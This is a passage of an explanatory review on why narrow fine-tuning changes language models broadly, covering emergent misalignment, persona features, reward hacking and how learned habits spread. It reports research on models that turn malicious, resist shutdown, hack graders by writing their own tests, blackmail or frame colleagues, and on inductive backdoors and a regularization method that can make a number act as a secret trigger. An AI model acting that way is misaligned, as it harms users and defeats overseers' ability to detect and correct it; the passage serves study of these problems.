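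On story prompts, the Think model used a wider range of words than the base model but told more similar stories. An automated judge still preferred its stories in over 97% of comparisons. Some loss of variety is desirable, because a model that stops making mistakes gives fewer different answers. After the researchers excluded incorrect answers, 38% of the loss remained on one programming test and 83% on a test of following instructions.

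Karouzos and colleagues conclude that nothing done after training can fix the problem by itself, but this goes further than their experiment, which only tested removing the model's reasoning step. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased the measured variety of answers. Unusual answers were often still available, but the default prompt rarely brought them out.

According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), fine-tuning on suitable data can move a model toward the right level of variety for a task, whether it starts out too uniform or too varied. A developer who wants varied replies therefore has to check the variety of the examples as well as the quality of each one.

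## Why can training on narrow examples change a model's whole behaviour?

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow topic can change its advice on unrelated topics, change the goals it states, or make it answer as if it were in a different century. Researchers found the best-known case by accident. They had trained GPT-4o to write insecure code for a study of whether models can describe their own learned behaviour, and when they asked it whether it was aligned with human values, it answered no. Betley, Tan and colleagues followed this up in *Emergent Misalignment* (February 2025), whose title became the name for broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

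### Insecure code and unrelated questions

The training data consisted of 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The users seemed to be beginners, and the assistant never mentioned the flaw. The researchers then gave the model prompts that had nothing to do with code. They asked for its thoughts about humans and AI, offered to grant it a wish, or told it they were bored. Some answers praised the Nazis or gave dangerous advice with no warning. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) quotes the line "Humans should be enslaved by AI" from one reply.

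Most of GPT-4o's answers stayed normal. The rate depended heavily on the questions and, in a base model, on the name given to the speaker:

| Model trained on insecure code | Test | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Eight questions selected after the fact | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 48 questions fixed in advance | 6% |
| Base model | Chat format calls the model "Assistant" | 58% |
| Base model | Chat format calls the model "User_2" | 6% |

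In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out the gap between the two GPT-4o figures. The original team picked the eight questions because they produced interesting answers, so 6% is the better guide to how GPT-4o responds to questions that weren't picked this way. In the base model, secure code led to misaligned answers only 2–3% of the time under either name. The large effect of the word "Assistant" makes some sense, since people expect an assistant to help them, and a hidden flaw in its code is stronger evidence of malice than one in a fellow user's code.

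Evans, one of the researchers, reported in a talk also called *Emergent Misalignment* that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers much more often than GPT-4o. Models also misbehaved more when a question was formatted as a coding request.

### The same code for a security class

The most informative part of the study is a control that changed only the requests. The user asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a computer security class. The assistant supplied the same kind of flawed code as before, but the model trained on these examples showed almost no misalignment on the test questions.

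The flawed code can't be the whole cause, then. The intention it implies depends on the context. An assistant that slips a vulnerability into a beginner's program is sabotaging the user, while one that writes the same lines for a teacher who requested them is doing what it was asked. Bayes' rule gives the same result. Suppose a malicious assistant would write insecure code unasked 90% of the time, and a helpful one would do so 3% of the time, through carelessness. Each unrequested flaw then multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious by 30. If the user asks for the flaw, both assistants would supply it about 90% of the time, so even 6,000 such examples leave the odds unchanged.

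The team also fine-tuned a separate model to comply with harmful requests. Its pattern of answers looked quite different from that of the insecure-code model, which still refused most such requests. This rules out the idea that training on insecure code simply removed the model's refusals.

Later tests complicate the security-class result. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models trained on the educational version still write insecure code about as often as those trained on the original data. When a standing instruction mentioned teaching a cybersecurity class, a small fraction of the answers to unrelated questions became misaligned. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found a significant effect in GPT-4.1 when test questions carried similar cues. A simple account based on implied intent doesn't easily explain this, because the class setting is what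 made the code innocent. The stated purpose clearly prevented most of the damage, but the training still did some harm.

### Bird names and Israeli dishes

Even harmless examples can change a model's whole behaviour. In December 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples for three epochs, or full passes through the data. In each example, the user asked for a bird species, and the reply was a name used in the 19th century but not today. Afterwards, the model behaved in other contexts as if it were living in that century. It described the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention, and when asked how many states the US has, it said 38, which was correct between 1876 and 1889.

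Other harmless datasets had similar effects. A model trained on the old German names of cities now in Poland or the Czech Republic acted as though it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. A model trained to name only Israeli foods when asked for a dish gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. In that model, features related to Israel in general became more active, but features for Israeli food did not. The researchers also showed that an attacker could use this kind of generalization to plant harmful behaviour with examples that each look innocent.

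"Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors" treats emergent misalignment as one instance of a broader phenomenon, weird generalization. This broader view is useful because it rules out explanations that only work for bad behaviour. Weaker safety training might explain why a model becomes malicious, but not why it would say the US has 38 states.

### Why a broad persona fits the examples

Betley, Cocola and colleagues offer an explanation based on Bayes' rule. A modern assistant would almost never answer 208 requests in a row with an archaic name. If it did so once in a hundred times, three such replies would favour a 19th-century speaker by about a million to one. Fine-tuning makes the training replies more probable, and it can do this by making the model act like someone who would give them.

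This explains why the model stops acting like a modern assistant about birds, but not why the change spreads to other subjects. Another rule predicts the replies equally well: use 19th-century names for birds and stay modern otherwise. As with the developer's lists about cooking, more examples of the same kind can't separate the two rules, so the model's prior determines which one it learns. Evans similarly points out that the insecure-code data contained no examples of good behaviour on other subjects, so the training did nothing to stop the assistant from becoming more malicious in general.

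Experiments with reinforcement learning support the idea that the broad change is easy for a model to find. In the original study, the bad replies might have carried a lot of hidden information about the character who wrote them. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) removed that possibility by rewarding OpenAI's o3-mini for inaccurate answers. The model received only a score, with no sample replies to imitate, yet it became broadly misaligned in several domains. In its written reasoning, it sometimes mentioned adopting a "bad boy" persona or other characters at odds with ChatGPT. A model's description of its own reasoning doesn't prove the cause, but the persona account does predict such remarks.

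### The cost of a narrow exception

Why might the prior favour the broad change? Soligo, Turner and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, looked for an answer in the weights. They mostly used a common method that leaves the original weights alone and learns a small addition:

W = W₀ + AB

W₀ holds the original weights, and A and B are two thin tables of numbers whose product is the change. The parameter norm measures the size of the learned change and is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers.

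The researchers first had to produce a model that gave bad medical advice but behaved well on everything else. Mixing in good advice on other topics did not work. They succeeded by adding a penalty to the training objective:

objective = loss on the bad advice + λ × change in the model's predictions on other topics

The loss falls as the training replies become more probable, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Adding this penalty made training favour a local change.

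The broad solution that ordinary fine-tuning finds reduced the loss on the medical examples more than the local solution did for a given norm. It was also more stable, in that random disturbances to it raised the loss less, and it had a larger effect on the model's predictions for ordinary pre-training text. Fine-tuning starts from the unchanged model and moves in small steps, so it would tend to reach a solution that reduces the loss a lot with a small change before one that needs a larger change. Limiting the bad behaviour to medicine requires a larger change because the network has to represent both the behaviour and the limits on it.

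This is the most concrete of the explanations, but it has gaps. Soligo and colleagues say that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that they have not tested whether the measures predict a new result. Training with the penalty may also have settled on a local solution when a more efficient one exists. Nobody has yet reported the same comparison for the bird names.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several schedules for raising and lowering the size of the training steps, hoping that one would lead to a less misaligned solution. No run produced a model that behaved clearly better on other topics with an equal or lower training loss, and the apparent differences between runs shrank with larger test samples. These results fit the view that ordinary training strongly favours the broad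 solution, though they cover only one model and one dataset.

### Does pre-training contain the right characters?

Betley, Cocola and colleagues suggest that pre-training makes the narrow behaviour harder to learn than the broad one. GPT-4.1's pre-training data included many texts by and about people from the 19th century, and presumably none about someone who talks as if they live in the 19th century only when asked to name a bird. The network would already have a way to represent the first kind of speaker, but would have to learn to represent the second from scratch. Training on 208 examples with a small addition to the weights leaves little room for that.

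The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Base models also show emergent misalignment, so the tendency doesn't depend on the later training that makes a model an assistant. Zhang and colleagues found that a pre-trained model's harmlessness on individual questions correlated at about 0.3 with the misaligned version's scores. Internal activity recorded before the narrow fine-tuning predicted 20–50% of the variation in scores afterwards. Earlier training therefore has some influence on which questions bring out bad answers.

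Changing the pre-training data doesn't necessarily help. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work by Tice and colleagues on models pre-trained on four different sets of data. Narrow fine-tuning caused misalignment in all of the models, including the one that had behaved best before fine-tuning. None of these studies tests the claim about speakers who change character on one topic. Testing it would require pre-training a model on many such speakers and checking whether it keeps its exceptions narrow.

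### Persona features inside the network

If fine-tuning brings out a character learned in pre-training, some internal trace of that character should become more active. Wang and colleagues searched for one in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal state into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They proceeded as follows:

1. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in areas such as health, law and car maintenance.
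2. They recorded which of 2.1 million features had become more active on unrelated test questions, and kept the top 1,000.
3. They strengthened or weakened each of these features artificially and checked whether the answers became more or less misaligned.

Ten features stood out. The strongest normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the toxic persona feature. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them. Several others respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

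This is much better evidence than a correlation because the intervention works in both directions. The feature was also noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although none of the answers counted as misaligned on the ordinary test. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined features associated with benevolent behaviour.

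Researchers at Anthropic reached a similar result in 2025 with a simpler method. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), the Anthropic team recorded a model's internal activity under an instruction to be evil and under an instruction to be kind, and called the difference between the two a "persona vector". Narrow fine-tuning shifted models along such vectors. Soligo and colleagues extracted a misalignment direction from each of several models trained on different bad datasets. The directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical, and removing one model's direction from another made the second model behave better.

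Misaligned behaviour varies with the training data, so a single evil character is too simple an explanation. In Wang and colleagues' tests, models trained on insecure code were more likely to talk about wanting control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. Obviously wrong training examples led to more absurd or satirical answers than subtly wrong ones did. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) therefore measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately and compares each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one. It describes the cause of the broad generalization as still contested.

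### Similarity to the training data

Li and colleagues dispute the persona account most directly. They argue that the effect is ordinary generalization, strongest on prompts that resemble the training data. Before any narrow fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's internal representation of each of 822 user prompts was from its average representation of the training prompts. After fine-tuning, answers to the more distant prompts were less evil, with an average correlation of −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset. They calculated the correlation from averages over groups of up to twenty prompts, at the layer where the relationship was strongest, so it overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt.

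Format mattered as well as content. When the researchers rewrote bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, the rate of misaligned answers fell by about half on average. They also found that the shared direction was less general than it had seemed:

| Direction removed from a model trained on bad medical advice | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5% |
| Its own misalignment direction | 1.3% |
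| The direction from an insecure-code model | 15.3% |

These results are a serious problem for the claim that all such models learn the same thing, but they are less damaging to the general idea that fine-tuning changes a model's persona. Li and colleagues mainly argue that fine-tuning must do something else, because models told to act evil did not show the link with distance. But the correlation varied widely among those models. It was +0.69 in one and −0.66 in another, and the second figure is almost the same as that model's correlation after fine-tuning. A persona might also be easier to trigger with prompts that resemble the examples that taught it, in which case distance and persona would both matter.

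*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* proposes another rival explanation, that the model is losing its inhibitions and returning to something like its pre-trained state. Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments give this some support, because models that started out better aligned got worse by more. But Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had few inhibitions to lose, because it had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Lost inhibitions probably account for part of the harm in some models, but not for the bird-name results.

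### How reliable is the effect?

Schreiber and Goldstein ran the largest replication, with more than a million answers. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, where training on insecure code instead of secure code worsened answers to a deception test by 23 percentage points. They then trained twelve open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters, twice each, and had them complete neutral sentences. After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 continued "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would" with "end the friendship". After training on insecure code, it described tracking the person down with a gun.

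Only two of the twelve models were significantly more misaligned in both runs, and each had over 200 billion parameters. Three others showed the effect in only one run. But when Soligo and colleagues trained models with at most 32 billion parameters on subtly bad advice about topics such as medicine, all of them became misaligned. In closely related work that Wang and colleagues cite, a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining coherent 99% of the time. The low success rate in the replication is therefore better evidence about insecure code as a training set than about the size a model needs to be.

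The two groups also disagree about timing. Schreiber and Goldstein report that models had learned 93% of the coding task, on average, before any significant misalignment appeared, and they conclude that training for too long causes it. Evans reports that models trained on secure code and models trained on insecure code differed very early in training, and that misalignment then grew gradually. The groups may disagree because they measured misalignment differently. Evans's team tracked the probabilities of particular words, which can shift long before enough answers change for the difference to be statistically significant. If the broad solution is the most efficient way to fit the examples, we would expect models to learn at least some of it while they learn the coding task.

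Surface features can distort these experiments too. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and further risky examples didn't make it misaligned again. But the safe replies were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the risky examples made the model misaligned again, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared. Wang and colleagues had reported a similar recovery in GPT-4o after 35 short training steps on secure code, a result worth checking for the same problem.

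### How artificial are the experiments?

Few developers would deliberately train a model on thousands of sabotaged programs, or on nothing but bird names. The evidence from more natural data is mixed. When Wang and colleagues used text written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Zhang and colleagues found broad misalignment after training on the lowest-rated answers from a chemistry question-and-answer site. The highest-rated answers to the same questions also had some effect, so bad content can't explain all of the misalignment.

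This has happened in at least one commercial product. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered after releasing Claude Opus 4.7 that a training dataset on business skills had made the model more dishonest. The company used what it learned to improve the training of Opus 4.8.

Narrow fine-tuning also leaves unusually strong marks on a network. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) fed 10,000 unrelated web texts to models before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in internal activity over the first five tokens. When they amplified this difference during a chat, the model produced text like its fine-tuning data. For example, a model trained on risky financial advice answered an unrelated request by recommending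 high-growth stocks.

The researchers then gave these clues to an automated investigator built on GPT-5. Across 33 fine-tuned models, it identified at least the broad subject of the training 91% of the time, asking each model at most five questions. Without the clues, it did so only 39% of the time, even with fifty questions.

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting, which means fitting the training data at the expense of everything else. Every example shares one theme, so the network can lower its loss by keeping that theme slightly active constantly. In two of the three models they examined, removing the trace improved predictions on ordinary text, as expected if the traces are overfitting. Adding one unrelated document for every ten training examples weakened the traces considerably, although some models learned the intended material less well. Broad chat training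 left little or no trace.

This could help explain why training on birds affects an answer about the number of states, since a theme that is always active can influence any reply. It also means that models trained on one theme may show stronger effects than models fine-tuned in the ordinary way, on examples that cover many subjects.

### Can anyone predict the side effects?

All the explanations above came after the experiments. Betley, Cocola and colleagues offer no general theory of which narrow datasets will have broad effects, and suspect one may be difficult to find. The distance measure from Li and colleagues is a partial exception, but it predicts only which questions will bring out misalignment in a model trained on data already known to cause it.

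To provide many more cases to study, Ye and colleagues used automated search to find 6,575 datasets, each with about 150 training examples that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour elsewhere. The side effects include resisting shutdown, acting distressed and talking like someone from the 19th century. They ran the search on a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, but 72% of the datasets had the same effect on all five of the other models they tried.

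They then asked machine-learning researchers to read some of the datasets and choose each one's side effect from a list of eight. The 21 people who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%, because many datasets have several side effects and any of them counted as correct. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86% on the same datasets. When the only correct answer was the effect that the search had aimed for, people scored 21% and the model scored 57%, while guessing would have scored 12.5%.

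So AI systems can already predict some side effects better than specialists can, at least when they choose from a short list, which a developer doesn't have. The effects in this collection are also often small, and some did not recur when the researchers trained on the same data again. Anyone preparing a narrow dataset still needs to train on it more than once and test the results on subjects that don't appear in the examples.

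## What decides whether a learned behaviour stays where it was taught?

Developers often fine-tune a model with the same instruction, called a system prompt, in front of every example. It might say "You are a helpful assistant" or describe a character. Some behaviours then appear only under that prompt, while others appear everywhere, as ChatGPT's goblins did. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* attributes the difference to the default persona, the helpful assistant that a model acts as when it has no system prompt. According to this account, the default persona influences the model's replies under every other persona, so changes to it from training spread widely, while changes to only a distant character stay with that character.

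In the small experiment that motivated the idea, researchers trained Qwen3-4B, without a system prompt, to accept harmful requests, and its acceptance rate rose from 0% to 100%. Adding an instruction to refuse such requests only partly restrained this new default, and the model still accepted 26.2% of them.

### Measuring the spread

The study measures how closely a behaviour stays with its training prompt by a narrowness score:

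narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

The average leaves out prompts that ask for the behaviour. If a model mentions goblins in 60% of its replies under the training prompt and 5% elsewhere, the score is 55 points. If the model learned the behaviour, a score near zero means the behaviour spread.

The researchers taught four behaviours: mentioning goblins, keeping mathematical reasoning short, agreeing with a user's wrong answer, and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task). They used fifteen training prompts for each behaviour. Some described a character, such as a plain assistant, a counsellor or an artificial being made by alchemists, and one was a string of random text. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each combination of behaviour and prompt, producing 120 versions.

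Before any of this training, they ran both models on 10,000 web texts under each prompt and averaged the internal state at the last token. They treated this average as the prompt's persona and measured its distance from the average with no system prompt. The further a prompt was from the default, the narrower the spread tended to be. The correlation, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. Distance therefore explains roughly half the variation in narrowness for Qwen and a third for Llama, which is enough to help rank prompts but not to predict an exact rate.

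A prompt that confines one learned behaviour well may confine another poorly. Under a prompt describing a nerdy, playful mentor, narrowness was 61.9 points for the goblin habit, 26.0 for agreeing with wrong answers and 18.5 for reward hacking.

### Where in the text the habit is attached

To find out which tokens a habit depended on, the researchers used activation patching, a method of replacing part of a network's internal state to see whether its behaviour changes. They gave the trained and untrained models the same text, then copied the untrained model's state into the trained one at a single layer. They copied it either at the tokens of the system prompt or at the markers that open the assistant's reply, which are the same in every conversation.

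When goblin mentions had stayed with the training prompt, patching the prompt's tokens removed many of them, but patching the markers had little effect. The model trained as a plain helpful assistant showed the opposite pattern. In most models, reward hacking depended more on the markers than on the prompt's tokens. In one of these models, patching the markers at layer 16 lowered the hacking rate from 72% to 46%.

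This makes sense, because a habit attached to the opening of every reply can appear in any reply. But the separation isn't complete, since the markers come after the system prompt and attention heads may already have copied information about the prompt into them.

### Earlier training can widen later spread

The correlation alone can't show that closeness to the default causes the spread, so the researchers tried to change the closeness. In one experiment, they trained a model on a behaviour with no system prompt, then trained it again under a particular character. When both stages taught the goblin behaviour, narrowness was 4.8 points, compared with 63.5 without the first stage.

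| Training | Goblins under the character's prompt | Goblins under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only (no system prompt) | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Second stage only (character prompt) | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Both stages | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Most of that drop is unsurprising, because the first stage had already taught the model to mention goblins everywhere. More interestingly, the second stage then raised the rate under other prompts from 46% to 68%, although it had left that rate close to zero when used alone. Training on goblins first also reduced the narrowness of a different behaviour, agreeing with wrong answers, from 20.7 to 7.4 points.

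In a second experiment, the researchers changed the distance directly by training models to respond to ordinary web text under a character's prompt as they would with no prompt. When they then taught the models a behaviour under that prompt, it spread more widely in all nine combinations they tried. For the playful mentor, the narrowness of agreeing with wrong answers fell from 26.0 to 5.6 points.

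One control weakens this evidence. Training that made one unrelated character respond like another hardly changed the mentor's distance from the default, yet the same score fell to 16.9. Narrowness for reward hacking rose from 18.5 to 26.0. Extra fine-tuning evidently has effects that the distance measure doesn't capture.

Training history also affected a much larger model. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as acceptable, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to hack. They hoped the documents would stop the hacking from leading to broader misalignment. Instead, the models' misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for hacking models that had not seen the documents. The study did not measure persona distance, so it supports the claim that training history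 matters but not the claim that persona distance explains why.

### Protecting the default persona

If changes to the default persona cause the spread, preventing those changes should contain it. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* tests this with persona-preserving regularization, which adds a penalty to the training objective:

objective = loss on the task + w × change in the model's responses with no system prompt

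The penalty, with weight w, has the same form as the one Soligo and colleagues used, but it protects the default prompt instead of other topics. The researchers tried it on models trained under "You are a helpful assistant":

| Model and behaviour | Ordinary training: training prompt | Ordinary training: other prompts | With penalty: training prompt | With penalty: other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
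| Qwen3-4B, goblins | 56.0% | 39.4% | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, goblins | 60.1% | 50.5% | 64.0% | 6.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, reward hacking | 69.0% | 69.5% | 74.2% | 10.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward hacking | 87.9% | 87.1% | 86.7% | 24.5% |

The penalty applied only to the default prompt, but it also reduced the behaviour under prompts that were not used in training. This is some of the best evidence that the default prompt has a wide influence.

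The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning on coding problems with a flawed grader. The model could earn full marks by writing its own test function that ran without an error. After ordinary training, it exploited this flaw and gave a wrong solution in 42–55% of its answers, depending on the system prompt. The rate was 53.6% even when the prompt told it not to hack. With the penalty, the rate was at most 0.2% under each of the four prompts.

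Accuracy with the penalty was 43–45%, about the same as with ordinary training. A more common penalty, which discourages change under the training prompt itself, also eliminated the hacking but kept less of the accuracy gain. The gains were only a few points and varied between runs, so the comparison of hacking rates is much more convincing than that of accuracy.

Here the penalty prevented hacking even under the training prompt, instead of confining it there. The paper suggests that this happened because in reinforcement learning the model has to produce a hack before training can reward it, whereas fine-tuning examples show the model the unwanted behaviour directly. A penalty that makes hacks rarer therefore leaves fewer of them to reward.

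The same method could help someone hide a harmful behaviour. After training on risky financial advice with one arbitrary number in its system prompt, Llama-3.1-8B gave misaligned answers to general questions 57.1% of the time with the number and 48.8% without it. With the penalty, these rates were 68.8% and 3.3%, which made the number a fairly effective secret trigger.

### Training on both sides of the boundary

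Another way to keep a behaviour local is to train the model on cases where the behaviour is wrong. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, rewarded OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems and penalized it for answering the same requests in plain language. Within 60 training steps, the rate of harmful answers to new requests in mathematical form rose from 8% to 82%. The rate also rose somewhat for requests rewritten as code, but barely for plain requests or ones set in a story.

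Mixing ordinary examples into the training data can accidentally confine a bad behaviour to situations that standard tests don't cover. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard test questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip. In another experiment, 90% of the training data was insecure code and the rest was ordinary chat. Fewer than 0.4% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the rate was 25% when the system prompt asked for answers in a code template.

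A model may also learn to apply a behaviour in situations its developers didn't intend. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "Is 5+8=13?" by saying that this was incorrect and then giving 13 as the correct answer. The question had apparently triggered a habit of correcting the user. The paper traces similar faults in Tülu 3, an open model with public training data, to accidental patterns in the fine-tuning examples. Many of the learned associations remained after later reinforcement learning.

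Even an explicit marker can have unintended effects. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) trained models to associate misbehaviour with an invented "quarantine" token, but prompts that negated the instruction often still brought out the misbehaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* found that a prompt was more likely to revive a suppressed behaviour if it produced internal states similar to those in training. Similar wording only partly predicted whether the behaviour would return. This supports measuring distance inside the network, as *The Persona Hierarchy Model* does.

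### Is the default persona really special?

A simpler explanation is that behaviour spreads to any context that resembles the training context. Many of the test prompts described ordinary assistants or familiar professions, so a training prompt far from the default may also have been far from most of the tests. Li and colleagues made a similar argument about test questions and misalignment. Comparing how well distance from the default and distance from each test prompt predict the spread would help separate the two explanations.

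*Story Imprinting* (2026) gives the simpler explanation some support in a larger model. It fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6 on stories in which characters were told not to do something, and helpful characters responded by talking about bees while dismissive ones talked about crows. It also swapped the two habits to check that neither was just easier to learn. In ordinary chats, the assistant adopted the helpful characters' habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' habit about 10% of the time. A system prompt that made the assistant dismissive reversed this preference. The model had therefore learned both habits, and its resemblance to the characters affected which one appeared more often, even when it wasn't using its default persona.

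Whether a learned behaviour spreads also depends on what the training prompt asks for. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction that requests or permits the unwanted behaviour during training, then remove the instruction afterwards. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, a strong inoculation prompt reduced emergent misalignment in 6.9-billion-parameter models from about 7% to 0.3% or less. Such prompts worked better than placebo prompts, so a distinctive phrase can't account for the whole effect. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) found that training a model to admit its errors spread less to other kinds of honesty when the prompt told it to admit errors. A prompt describing a thoroughly honest persona increased the spread in two of four tasks.

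In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, each behaviour had the same examples under every prompt, so the amount of data can't explain the differences between prompts. It can still affect how far a behaviour spreads overall. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute emergent misalignment to training for too long, and they eliminated it by stopping early.

Pre-training is harder to rule out as a factor. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pre-trained 278 small networks on statements about the positions of cities, varying only the random starting values and the order of the data. All the networks reached similar losses. They then fine-tuned the networks to calculate angles between cities within the Americas or within the rest of the world. On questions that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. Copying a good network's internal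 representation into two poor ones raised their accuracy to 27–28%, while copying its outputs did not help. This toy problem tests a skill rather than a habit, but it shows that models with similar pre-training losses can generalize very differently from the same examples. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* tested only two pre-trained models, both small.

### Does reinforcement learning change the answer?

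The type of training may affect which prompts keep a behaviour from spreading. Mallen, a co-author of early work on inoculation prompting, points out that prompts giving general permission to misbehave worked well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, while fine-tuning on fixed examples needed prompts that described the exact misbehaviour. Developers can write a prompt that specific only if they already know how the model will misbehave.

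Results from reinforcement learning also seem to conflict. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, an inoculation prompt still left reward hacking at 23–45%. Jose and Stastny found that such a prompt kept misalignment close to the level of models that had never learned to hack. But they measured broader misconduct, such as blackmail and framing a colleague, and their models continued to hack the coding tasks. An inoculation prompt may therefore limit broader misconduct more reliably than it limits hacking. The models also differed in size, at 4 and 70 billion parameters.

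Good behaviour can also spread through reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5% of a model's training data with health conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as honesty and caution. It outperformed a model trained equally long on the usual data in 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. The study did not vary the training prompt, so it can't show whether closeness to the default persona helped.

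### Choosing a prompt for local behaviour

Training a model under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" is a poor way to keep a learned behaviour local. Reward hacking learned under that prompt was just as common under other prompts. A company that uses it to teach a model to answer complaints briefly should expect brief replies elsewhere too. A more distinctive prompt would probably help, especially if the training data also includes ordinary requests answered in the usual way without that prompt. The company would still need to test the model under other prompts, including some that resemble the training prompt.

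Later training can spread a behaviour beyond the character it was taught with, even when that character is distinctive. In the small-model experiments, goblin references taught under the nerdy mentor's prompt mostly stayed there, whereas ChatGPT's spread well beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had reused some of the model's replies as fine-tuning examples, and in the two-stage experiment, training on goblin references without the character's prompt made them spread. Anyone who reuses replies from a specialized character should therefore check them for the character's habits first.

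## Do people make the same mistakes with worked examples?

People also take the wrong lesson from examples, but they usually generalize too little. They study the solution to one problem and then fail to use it on another that needs the same method but looks different. Psychologists began measuring this decades before language models existed, and they test separately whether people remember a relevant example and whether they can apply it.

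*Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer* (Holyoak and Koh, 1987) defines a feature of a problem as structural if it affects which solutions will work, and surface if it doesn't. Splitting a restaurant bill among five friends and dividing a field among five heirs are structurally similar, because both call for division. Splitting a restaurant bill and adding up two restaurant bills are similar only on the surface.

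### A fortress and a tumour

*Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) used a puzzle about a patient with an inoperable stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would affect neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions at once, so that they are strong only where they meet.

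Before trying the tumour puzzle, some students read about a general who wanted to capture a fortress. The roads were mined, and a large force would set off the mines but a small group would not, so he sent small groups down several roads to arrive together. Among students who had no story, 8% found the matching solution to the puzzle, compared with 76% of those who read the story and knew they should use it.

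Few students thought of the story by themselves. In another experiment, students memorized it along with two irrelevant stories, supposedly for a study of recall, and then worked on the puzzle. When the instructions mentioned that one of the stories might help, 11 of 12 students solved it. Without that hint, 3 of 15 did, and probably only one of them had used the story. Both groups recalled about three-quarters of the story, so poor memory doesn't explain the difference. These groups were small, and the rate without a hint was higher in some other experiments. Holyoak and Koh say that typically 10% of people solve the puzzle with no story, 30% with a story and 75% after a hint.

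Students could also carry over too much. In one experiment, they first invented their own plans for the general. Of the 24 who suggested sending small groups one after another down a single road, ten later suggested spreading the ray treatment over time, compared with three of the other 21. Spreading out the treatment can't work, because the rays damage tumour and healthy tissue equally however the doctor times them. The instructions asked for every idea, even ones the students later rejected, so some of the ten may not have thought it would work.

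A good example may also keep people from thinking of other ideas. Students who had read the fortress story proposed an average of 1.1 other solutions, compared with 2.0 for students who had read nothing. With ten people in each group, the difference could be due to chance.

### Finding an example and using it

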